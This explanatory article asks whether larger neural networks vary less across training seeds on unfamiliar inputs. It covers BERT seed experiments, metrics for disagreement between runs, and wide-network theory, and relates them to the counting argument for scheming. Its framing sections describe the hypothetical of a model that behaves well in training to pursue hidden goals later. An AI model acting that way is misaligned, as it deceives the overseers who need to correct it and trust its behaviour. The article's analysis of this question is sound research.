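# Do larger neural networks vary less from one training run to the next on unfamiliar inputs, and does it matter for the counting argument for scheming?

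## The counting argument and why repeated training runs bear on it

Run-to-run variance is how much trained neural networks differ when only the random choices in training change. These networks usually score almost alike on inputs that resemble their training data, but they can behave quite differently on unfamiliar ones. This variance matters to anyone who has to rely on a single trained model. It also matters in AI safety, because the counting argument for expecting deceptive AI systems starts from the idea that training data do not determine a model's goals or its behavior on other inputs. If larger networks vary less, that may be a reason to reexamine this idea.

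### Training, seeds and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The algorithm is usually some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and it repeats this step many thousands of times. A random number generator determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the seed is the number that initializes the generator. Changing only the seed gives a new run of the same recipe.

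Language models usually go through two stages of training. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes both for the Google model of the same name. In pretraining, the model processed about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with some of the words hidden, and had to predict the hidden words from those around them. This needs no human labels. In fine-tuning, the researchers started from the pretrained weights, added a small output layer, and trained the whole network further on labeled examples of one task. Fine-tuning takes much less computation, and each of their results took at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors.

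A seed determines much more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. A pretraining seed sets all the starting weights, while a fine-tuning seed sets only the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used the larger version of BERT, with 2,048 of the 340 million weights starting at random. On each of three of its datasets, the study ran all 625 combinations of 25 output-layer seeds and 25 data-order seeds.

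Whether the random seed matters depends on which inputs the network is tested on. In-distribution inputs are new examples of the same kind as the training data, and standard test sets consist of them. Out-of-distribution inputs are of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) makes the contrast precise. Let R(f) be the average loss of a trained network f on inputs from the training distribution. A training pipeline searches for an f with low R(f), and it is underspecified if it could return many networks with about equally low R(f). Those networks may behave very differently on another distribution, and if the pipeline selects networks only by R(f), its choice among them is arbitrary.

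D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data. As an example of a data flaw, they cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks did predict the label in the training images, so one would expect every run to rely on them. Underspecification, by contrast, appears as disagreement between runs. D'Amour and colleagues found it in every application they tested, from computer vision and medical imaging to language processing and health records, and *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) still treats variation across seeds as its usual sign in practice.

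### The counting argument for scheming

Scheming means behaving well in training in order to gain power later, for goals the developers did not intend. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the fullest case for expecting it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, coherently goal-directed, aware of its own situation, and trained by the ordinary methods of pretraining followed by fine-tuning on human feedback. Much of that estimate rests on a counting argument.

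The argument compares the different models that would all earn high reward in training, reward being whatever score the training process tries to raise. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within one episode of training. A model that is not a schemer has to value gold coins, or something that goes very closely with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness. Any of those goals would give it a reason to collect coins now, so as to be in a position to pursue what it values later. In its strict form the argument runs:

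1. Models that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of long-term goals and still earn high reward, provided that scheming is in fact a good strategy for reaching them.
3. So there are more possible high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 relies on a more general claim, the underdetermination premise, that good performance in training is compatible with many different behaviors and goals outside training. Without this premise, the argument would have no alternative goals to count.

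Carlsmith is unsure about the move from step 3 to step 4. It works if training picks among the high-reward models roughly at random, and he sees no clear reason to think it does. He notes that people build cars even though almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car. In a toy calculation, he supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't, and that one step of gradient descent can cut the space of goals in half. A hundred such steps would then cancel the schemers' whole advantage in numbers, and a very large training run may contain more than a million steps. The ratio is invented, as he says, but the calculation still shows how selection could outweigh a large advantage in numbers.

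The version to which he gives most weight is looser. He calls it the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, again assuming that scheming is a good strategy.
2. So without some strong further account of why training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

In this version of the argument, the number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously, but it no longer determines how likely scheming is. Carlsmith calls the argument unprincipled and informal, but says it still influences him.

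Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would imply that networks always overfit, fitting their training data but failing on everything new. Among functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new inputs than succeed, yet trained networks mostly generalize well. Belrose and Pope make this objection to both the strict and the hazy versions of the counting argument.

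The counting argument is still disputed, and *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) objects that the answer depends on how one chooses to describe the space of possibilities before counting. Much of the dispute concerns inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to favor some of the functions that fit the data over others. Researchers can't measure this bias by listing every function that fits a large dataset, but they can repeat the same training recipe with a new seed and compare the results, since each run is a sample of what the procedure tends to produce. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), a post written with AI alignment in mind, lists variance across runs first among the properties it proposes measuring. It asks whether behavior on new inputs and internal structure vary from run to run, and whether "deceptiveness" and "goal" would also vary in more capable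 models.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The experiment that clearly showed seed variation was about grammar. It used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, the standard training set, has about 393,000 such pairs.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that a network could do well on MNLI by answering that the hypothesis follows from the premise whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They counted 2,158 training examples that supported this shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. Even those 261 were weak evidence against it, because 133 of them had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a network could handle these with a separate rule about negation.

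So they built a test set, HANS, of 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates, and in half of the templates the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The simplest of these is the subject-object swap. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor," but the second does not follow from the first. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and crowd workers averaged 76%. A copy of BERT that the researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI got none of the swaps right.

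The problem was largely in the training data. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, which made it about 8% larger, and trained BERT again, it did very well on HANS. This suggests that BERT could represent the right rule, but little in the original MNLI data favored that rule over the shortcut.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same MNLI examples for three passes. They differed only in the output layer's random starting weights and the order of the examples.

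On new MNLI examples the copies were nearly interchangeable. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples and wrong on the same 526. On subject-object swaps, however, accuracy ranged from 0.0%, the same as in the earlier study, to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%.

The swap is one of five kinds of HANS item in which the hypothesis reuses scattered words of the premise but does not follow from it. Guessing would score 50% on each kind.

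| Kind of item | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
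| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On passives, in the last row, the copies agreed almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. HANS has six broad categories of items, and the copies were reasonably consistent on the other five. On items where the shortcut gives the right answer, nearly every copy was right nearly every time. So an unfamiliar input does not by itself make runs diverge, and runs that agree on one may all be wrong.

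McCoy and colleagues offer an explanation for the spread, though they did not test it. The loss can be pictured as a landscape where each point is a possible setting of the weights and height is error. Training moves downhill until it settles in a low spot, called a local minimum. If many minima are about equally deep, the training data don't favor one over another, and small details such as the order of the examples decide where a run ends up. Some of these minima correspond to networks that track who did what to whom, and others to networks that mostly match words. On this account, runs could be made more consistent by using a model with a stronger inductive bias, which would favor some minima over others, or by training on more kinds of sentence, so that fewer minima correspond to networks that ignore grammar.

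This older experiment tested only one model size, the smaller BERT, which has 110 million parameters and is tiny by present standards. The copies also shared one pretraining run, so the experiment could not measure how much variation would have been added by pretraining each copy separately from random weights. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the copies would then have varied even more.

### From the BERT runs to larger models

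The result soon came up in the debate about scheming. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used it as evidence for what he calls high path dependence, the view that separate runs can reach very different models depending on the route each takes through training. He contrasted this with low path dependence, in which similar runs all converge on essentially the same simple solution. He thought both were possible and leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

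A toy example in the talk, which Hubinger credits to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, shows that training runs can agree even when the data doesn't determine the answer. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one outline from red shapes of another, and is then shown the same outlines with the colors reversed. A rule about color and a rule about outline fit the training data equally well, yet according to Hubinger the network always learns color, so the training procedure determines the answer. For BERT on the swaps, neither the data nor the training procedure determined the answer, since repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds gave models that behaved differently.

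Hubinger made his counting argument about the case in which training runs converge. He reasoned that a deceptive model can care about almost anything in the long term, so training needs to specify less to produce one, and every run might produce that same kind of model. This leaves open whether a smaller spread in larger models would count against the underdetermination premise, even if a spread like BERT's supports it.

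## How disagreement between runs is measured

To find out whether larger models vary less, researchers need to measure how much two runs differ in a way that allows weak and strong models to be compared fairly. Several common measures don't allow this. For example, raw disagreement between runs tends to fall as accuracy rises, even if the runs' mistakes are no more alike.

### Accuracy and individual answers

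The simplest measure is the spread of accuracy across seeds. If S runs have accuracies a₁ to a_S with mean m, their standard deviation is

SD = √[ ((a₁ − m)² + … + (a_S − m)²) / S ].

This doesn't account for which questions each run got right. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned models that are both 60% accurate but share only 20% of their predictions. On two-option questions, that is the smallest overlap possible, because two models that are each right on 60% of the questions must both be right on at least 20%.

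Their experiments show a milder version of this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a refined version of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points. Yet pairs of the fine-tuned models gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average.

The disagreement rate captures that movement. For two runs h and h′ it is

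D(h, h′) = share of inputs x for which h(x) ≠ h′(x).

Computing the disagreement rate doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it also works on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has labeled or that have no right answer. That is useful here because the underdetermination premise is about behavior in general, not only test scores. Because the rate doesn't measure correctness, a low rate may mean that the runs are all correct or that they share a mistake, as the BERT copies did on passive sentences.

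### Why disagreement falls as accuracy rises

Disagreement is closely tied to accuracy. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds. Two networks that each have test error e can disagree on anywhere from none of the test images to a fraction 2e of them. The measured disagreement rate was close to e. When only the seed differed, the rate was slightly lower, with e typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

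Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and average error to calibration, which here means that the share of runs choosing a label equals how often that label is correct. On images that 70% of runs label "cat" and 30% label "dog", two runs picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If the runs are calibrated, 70% of these images are cats, which 30% of runs get wrong, and 30% are dogs, which 70% of runs get wrong. The average error is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%.

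Disagreement between runs doesn't always match test error. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on a different style of image from the one they had trained on. The match held approximately for many pairs of styles, but for pretrained networks it failed from photos to cartoons or sketches, and from sketches to photos. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, so the rule is least dependable where runs differ most. The match also failed for the 100 BERT copies, which were wrong on about 16% of new MNLI examples but disagreed with each other on only 6.9%.

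Where the rule holds, a larger model with half the error will also have about half the disagreement. Its runs behave more alike only because they are right more often. We can infer little from this about inputs where accuracy doesn't improve, or where no answer is correct.

### Correcting for accuracy

More accurate models have less room to disagree. Suppose two small classifiers each answer yes-or-no questions with 60% accuracy and agree on 76% of them, while two larger ones each have 90% accuracy and agree on 91%. The drop in disagreement from 24% to 9% isn't by itself strong evidence that scale makes models more alike, because the larger pair could disagree on far fewer questions to begin with. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that two models with 95% accuracy will be both right or both wrong on at least 90% of items, even if they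 never make the same mistake.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to deal with this. It compares the observed agreement with what one would expect from two models of the same accuracy whose mistakes are independent. Let A be the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent models would both be right on a share a₁a₂ and both be wrong on a share (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). The agreement expected by chance is then

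C = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

A value of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same items, 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative values mean they agree less often than that.

For the small pair, C = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. For the larger pair, C = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The two pairs have the same error consistency.

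| | Two models at 60% | Two models at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48% | 85.5% |
| Both wrong | 28% | 5.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 24% | 9% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 48% | 18% |
| Error consistency | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both columns the models disagree exactly half as often as independent models would, so κ is 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, κ is the share of responses that the second would have to copy from the first, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. Each pair therefore behaves as if one model had copied half its responses from the other. Because this share is the same in both columns, the fall in disagreement comes entirely from higher accuracy.

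The correction can also reverse a comparison. On QNLI, another two-option task in the RoBERTa experiments, the copies averaged 94.53% accuracy. They disagreed on 3.2% of items, against 5.2% on BoolQ, so by raw disagreement they were more alike on QNLI. But applying the formula to the figures Zhou and colleagues report gives an error consistency of about 0.69 on QNLI and 0.79 on BoolQ, so relative to chance the copies were more alike on BoolQ.

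Error consistency is a special case of Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that researchers often use to compare human raters. Cohen's kappa has the same formula but normally compares the answers themselves. Its chance agreement comes from how often each rater uses each label:

C = p₁(1)p₂(1) + … + p₁(K)p₂(K),

where p₁(k) is the share of items to which the first rater gives label k. Nothing in this refers to the right answer, so two models can score highly just because both are accurate. Suppose the labels are evenly split and two models make independent mistakes. At 60% accuracy they agree on 52% of items, and Cohen's kappa is (0.52 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.04. At 90% they agree on 82%, and it is 0.64. Error consistency is 0 in both cases. A study that used Cohen's kappa on labels could therefore report that larger models had converged when their mistakes were still unrelated.

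Two models with very different accuracies can't have high error consistency, whatever their mistakes look like. Klein and colleagues point out that the score is always 0 if exactly one model is perfect, and undefined if both are, because there are no errors to compare. The score is also noisy. In their simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and it was especially wide when accuracy was close to 0% or 100%. This makes error consistency harder to use in studies of scale, because the largest models often score near 100%.

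The measure also ignores which wrong answer a model gives. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) criticizes it for making no distinction among items that both systems get wrong, although the systems may give very different wrong answers to them. This can't matter when a question has two options, since only one is wrong, but with ten options two models that miss the same question may have chosen different answers.

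Even a high score doesn't show that two models work the same way internally. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which take different steps but always produce the same output. They regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

The measures so far treat each model as giving one definite answer. But language models assign probabilities to the possible answers, and reducing these to the most likely answer can exaggerate or hide a difference between models. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models count as disagreeing even though their probabilities are almost the same. A model that gives the options 99% and 1% counts as agreeing with one that gives them 51% and 49%.

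Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, to use these probabilities and to distinguish between different wrong answers. It keeps the formula (A − C) / (1 − C) but redefines both parts. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

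A = average over questions of [ p₁(o₁)p₂(o₁) + p₁(o₂)p₂(o₂) + … ],

where p₁(o) is the probability that the first model gives to option o. For chance agreement, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Independent models are assumed to spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, so

C = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1).

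Two models that miss a ten-option question thus get credit for agreement only to the extent that they favor the same wrong option.

CAPA depends on how confident the models are, which complicates comparisons across scale. Suppose two identical models give the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question. Observed agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, chance agreement is also 0.68, and CAPA is 0. If two identical models are instead completely certain of every answer and right on 80% of them, they always agree and CAPA is 1. Goel and colleagues prove that the score stays below 1 whenever the models have any doubt and approaches 1 as they become certain of the correct answers. So if larger models are more confident, CAPA could rise for that reason alone. Giving each model's chosen option a probability of 1 removes this effect but discards the extra detail in the probabilities.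 Goel and colleagues applied CAPA only to multiple-choice questions, because comparing free text is still difficult.

For ordinary text, researchers can compare two models' predictions for the next token, a word or piece of a word. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one prediction p to another, q, is

KL(p, q) = sum over tokens t of p(t) × log[ p(t) / q(t) ].

The KL divergence between two runs' next-token predictions, p and q, is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as q gives lower probability to tokens that are likely under p. If p gives two words 50% each and q gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 with natural logarithms, or 0.37 with p and q swapped. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) average the divergence over pairs of seeds and many passages of text. They use this expected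 KL divergence to track disagreement between runs of Pythia, a family of open language models with several training runs at each size.

They prefer this measure to correlation, which earlier studies had used to compare seeds, because correlation doesn't measure how close two models' probabilities are. Two untrained networks both give every token nearly equal probability, so their predictions are almost identical, but their small deviations from equal probability are random and the correlation is near zero. Two models that base their predictions only on how common each word is, and differ only in how sharply they favor common words, would have a correlation near 1 despite giving different probabilities.

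Expected KL divergence isn't corrected for accuracy either. Untrained networks get a very low value because none of them has learned anything. The measure also requires models that divide text into the same tokens, so it works for training runs that differ only in their seed, but not for most comparisons between different developers' models. Researchers can't learn much about rare or unfamiliar inputs from an average over ordinary text, so they need to select those inputs and measure them separately.

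### Removing the noise of a finite test set

Another problem with the spread of accuracy across seeds is that some of it comes from the particular items in the test set. If two runs are equally good overall but miss different items, one may do better on one set of 10,000 images and worse on the next. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to remove this part of the spread. This leaves the distribution-wise variance, which is the variance between runs in the accuracy they would have on an unlimited supply of test items.

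Let eᵢ equal 1 if a run gets test item i wrong and 0 if it gets the item right. A run's error on n items is the average of e₁ to eₙ. By the usual formula for the variance of an average, its variance across runs is

Var(test error) = (1/n²) × [ sum over i of Var(eᵢ) + sum over pairs i ≠ j of Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) ].

The first sum adds up the variance of each item taken alone. If a fraction εᵢ of runs get item i wrong, then Var(eᵢ) = εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), as for a biased coin. This variance exists even when every run is equally good. The second sum adds up the covariances, which measure whether runs that miss item i also tend to miss item j. If some runs are worse than others, they will miss more items of every kind, and the covariances will be positive on average.

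The distribution-wise variance depends only on covariances of this second kind. A run's true error is the average of its mistakes over the whole distribution. Squaring its deviation from the mean therefore multiplies two such averages together, and the result is the average covariance between two items drawn independently. Pairs of different test items are draws of exactly this sort, but an item paired with itself is not. So the estimate averages over the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different items and leaves out the rest:

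σ̂² = [ 1 / (n(n − 1)) ] × sum over i ≠ j of Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ).

Rearranging the first equation gives a form that is much easier to compute:

σ̂² = [ n / (n − 1) ] × [ Var(test error) − (1/n²) × sum over i of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ].

The estimate subtracts the variance that independent mistakes would produce from the observed variance, then scales the result up very slightly. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible test sets equals the true value.

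Jordan applied it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. He trained the same small network 60,000 times with different seeds, each time for 64 passes over the data. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. If mistakes on different images were independent, the standard deviation would have been 0.145%. The square root of the difference between the squares of these two figures is about 0.03%, and Jordan's estimate of the distribution-wise standard deviation is 0.033%. About 95% of the observed variance was therefore test-set noise.

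A simpler check supports this. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. After 4 passes through the training data, the distribution-wise standard deviation was still 0.52%, so longer training had removed most of the real differences between runs.

These runs were almost equally accurate, but they differed on individual images. With longer training of 128 passes, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images. Keeping the seed fixed and changing a single starting weight by 0.1% produced nearly as much disagreement, 5.14%. Distribution-wise variance can therefore be tiny even when runs disagree considerably on individual inputs, because the differences cancel out in the total.

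Jordan also showed that the spread in test-set accuracy between runs depends on how accurate the model is. For two-class problems where runs are calibrated and true accuracy varies little between them, the variance is approximately the average error divided by 2n, where n is the number of test items. With 10,000 items, the standard deviation would be about 0.22 percentage points for a model with 10% error and 0.07 for one with 1% error. A larger, more accurate model would therefore appear more stable across seeds than a smaller one, even if their true accuracies were equally stable.

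### More variance on unfamiliar images

The result changes when the test images differ from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. He then estimated the distribution-wise standard deviation on five test sets.

| Test set | Relation to the training images | Distribution-wise SD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same distribution | 0.034% |
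| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected to match the original | 0.071% |
| ObjectNet | Shifted | 0.179% |
| ImageNet-R | Shifted, with many sketch-like images | 0.181% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted, sketches | 0.257% |

The standard deviation was more than seven times as large on sketches as on the validation set, so the variance was more than fifty times as large. Because the estimator removes test-set noise, this variation reflects real differences between the networks. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ on average by more than one point on sketches.

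Runs that did well on one shifted set did not always do well on the others. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet and only weakly related to accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains sketches, explaining about 14% of its variance. The seed therefore seems to affect particular abilities that the training data did not fully determine, rather than how well a network handles unfamiliar images in general. This is closer to what the underdetermination premise requires.

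Jordan wrote that the cause was unknown, but that the pattern fits earlier work on logistic regression, a much simpler model whose behavior depends more on the starting weights when inputs fall outside the range of the training data. His experiment tested only one network size on ImageNet, so it doesn't show whether a larger network would have less of the excess variance he found under distribution shift. The differences between runs are tiny compared with the spread among BERT copies on subject-object swaps, though an average over thousands of varied sketches may hide larger differences on narrower kinds of image.

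### Randomness in training and randomness in answering

An image classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same image. Language models often don't, because the software that runs them usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. If a trained model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, two answers from that same model will differ 42% of the time. Researchers who compare one sampled answer from each of two training runs may mistake this randomness for a difference between the runs. The two are easy to confuse because people use "seed" both for the number that controls sampling and for the one that controls randomness in training.

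Greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token, removes random sampling as a source of disagreement between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used it with a fixed set of 1,000 test items, so any spread across fine-tuning seeds had to come from training. The variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of uncertainty expected from the choice of items. However, greedy decoding makes two runs that assign the same answer 51% and 99% probability look identical, though they would behave very differently in use.

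The alternative is to test each trained model several times. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this with small agents that learn to find an object in a simulated grid world. He trained 60 of them, 30 seeds for each of two designs, and tested each three more times with its weights fixed. For each design, he modeled the result of seed s on map m in repetition r as

y = overall mean + seed effect + map effect + seed-by-map effect + noise.

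The seed effect means that some runs are better overall, and the map effect means that some maps are harder for every run. The seed-by-map effect means that different runs do well on different maps, and the noise is the variation when the same agent tries the same map again. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks had almost no seed effect but a large seed-by-image effect. The disagreement rate reflects both the seed effect and the seed-by-image effect, while the distribution-wise variance reflects only the seed effect.

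How researchers summarize a run can change which source of variation is largest. Reveron-Fonseca also classified each run as having learned the task or not, based on whether its success rate crossed a threshold during training. Noise from the test episodes accounted for 76% of the variation in this classification. Detecting a 10-point gap between the two designs would take about ten seeds per design using the final success rate, but about a hundred using the classification. Researchers therefore need to test the same weights repeatedly before claiming that some runs learned a skill and others did not.

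More testing can't make up for a shortage of training runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write the variance of one run's measured score, when each run has its own test sample, as

Var(score) = σ² + v,

where σ² is the real variance between seeds and v is the noise from the test items. A larger test set shrinks v but leaves σ² unchanged, and only more runs can make the average more precise beyond that point. They worked through an earlier comparison of two training methods, scored on how well the models told familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With two runs per method, the chance of establishing that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 3%, even if they were exactly equal. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 12 runs per method.

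## Why wider networks can vary less from run to run

Adding layers makes a neural network deeper, and adding units to each layer makes it wider. A theoretical reason to expect run-to-run variance to fall with width is that a wide network's output combines contributions from many randomly initialized units, whose random differences partly cancel. Whether the variance of a trained network disappears as width grows depends on how one scales the weights.

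### Averaging many random units

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units. Its output on an input x is

f(x) = (1/n) × [ c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙσ(aₙ·x + bₙ) ].

Unit i computes a weighted sum of the input, aᵢ·x + bᵢ, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ. The network multiplies each unit's result by a further weight cᵢ and averages over the units. Before training, the seed sets every unit's weights independently, from the same distribution. If one unit's contribution on x has mean zero and variance s²(x) across seeds, then

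Var[f(x)] = (1/n²) × n × s²(x) = s²(x) / n.

Suppose one unit's contribution has a standard deviation of 2. With 100 units, the standard deviation of the output is 0.2. Quadrupling the width to 400 units halves it to 0.1.

This holds for every input, familiar or not, but s(x) can differ from one input to another. If s(x) is ten times as large on an unusual input as on a familiar one, the network needs a hundred times the width to reach the same standard deviation on the unusual input.

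Training complicates the argument because the units stop being independent. Each update depends on the network's total error, to which all the units contribute. But in a very wide network each unit supplies only a tiny part of the output, and the total hardly depends on the seed, so every unit trains in nearly the same conditions in every run. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the result for infinite width. The average over units becomes an average over a smooth distribution of units, and a differential equation determines how that distribution changes during training. Researchers call this the mean-field limit.

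Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this kind of limit to deep networks. Their maximal update parametrization scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that every layer changes as much as it can while the outputs stay bounded as width grows. They show that in any limit of this kind the untrained network outputs zero on every input, and that its output after any fixed number of training steps is deterministic. Two infinitely wide networks with different starting weights would therefore give the same output on any input, however little it resembled the training data. The training procedure would determine that output even on inputs where the data left it open, but it might not be the output the developers wanted.

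The result applies only when both networks process the same training examples in the same order and the number of training steps does not grow with width. It also describes the limit as width grows, and doesn't establish how wide a real network must be before its answer on a particular unfamiliar input varies little from run to run.

### Neural-tangent scaling leaves some variance

Neural-tangent scaling divides the sum over units by √n instead of n. The variance of the untrained output is then (1/n) × n × s²(x) = s²(x), which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. As n grows, the amount that training moves each weight shrinks toward zero, so the hidden units keep the features they started with. The many small changes are together still enough to fit the training data.

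Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out how much such networks differ between seeds. Their formula assumes squared error as the loss, a small learning rate, and training that continues until the network fits the data. It uses two functions of a pair of inputs:

- K(x, x′) is the covariance, across seeds, between an untrained network's outputs on x and x′.
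- Θ(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output on x. At infinite width it is the same for every seed.

Let X stand for all the training inputs and Y for their labels, and let f₀ be the untrained network. Define w = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹, a row of numbers, one per training example, which determines how much fitting each example moves the output on x. The trained output is

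f(x) = wY + f₀(x) − w f₀(X).

The part wY is the same for every seed. All the variation comes from f₀(x), the starting output on x, and from w f₀(X), the correction that training makes on x while it removes the random starting outputs on the training examples. The variance across seeds is therefore

Var[f(x)] = K(x, x) + w K(X, X) wᵀ − 2 w K(X, x).

- K(x, x) is the variance of the untrained network on x.
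- w K(X, X) wᵀ is the variance of the correction. It is positive because the correction depends on each network's random starting outputs.
- 2 w K(X, x) is twice the covariance between the correction and the starting output on x. When the two rise and fall together, the correction cancels randomness on x, so the formula subtracts this term.

A case with one training example x₁, where K(x, x) and K(x₁, x₁) are both 1, shows how the terms combine. If x is the training example itself, then w = 1 and K(x₁, x) = 1, and the variance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 because every network has learned the label. For a somewhat similar input with w = 0.5 and K(x₁, x) = 0.6, the variance is 1 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.65. For an input that training on x₁ doesn't affect, w = 0 and the variance stays at 1, its value before training, and more width would not reduce it.

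Lee and colleagues checked the formula on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units each, trained on 128 examples. The spread of the networks' outputs closely followed the prediction throughout training. They measured the spread on blends of two training inputs from different classes, which lie between familiar points, and did not test a new kind of input.

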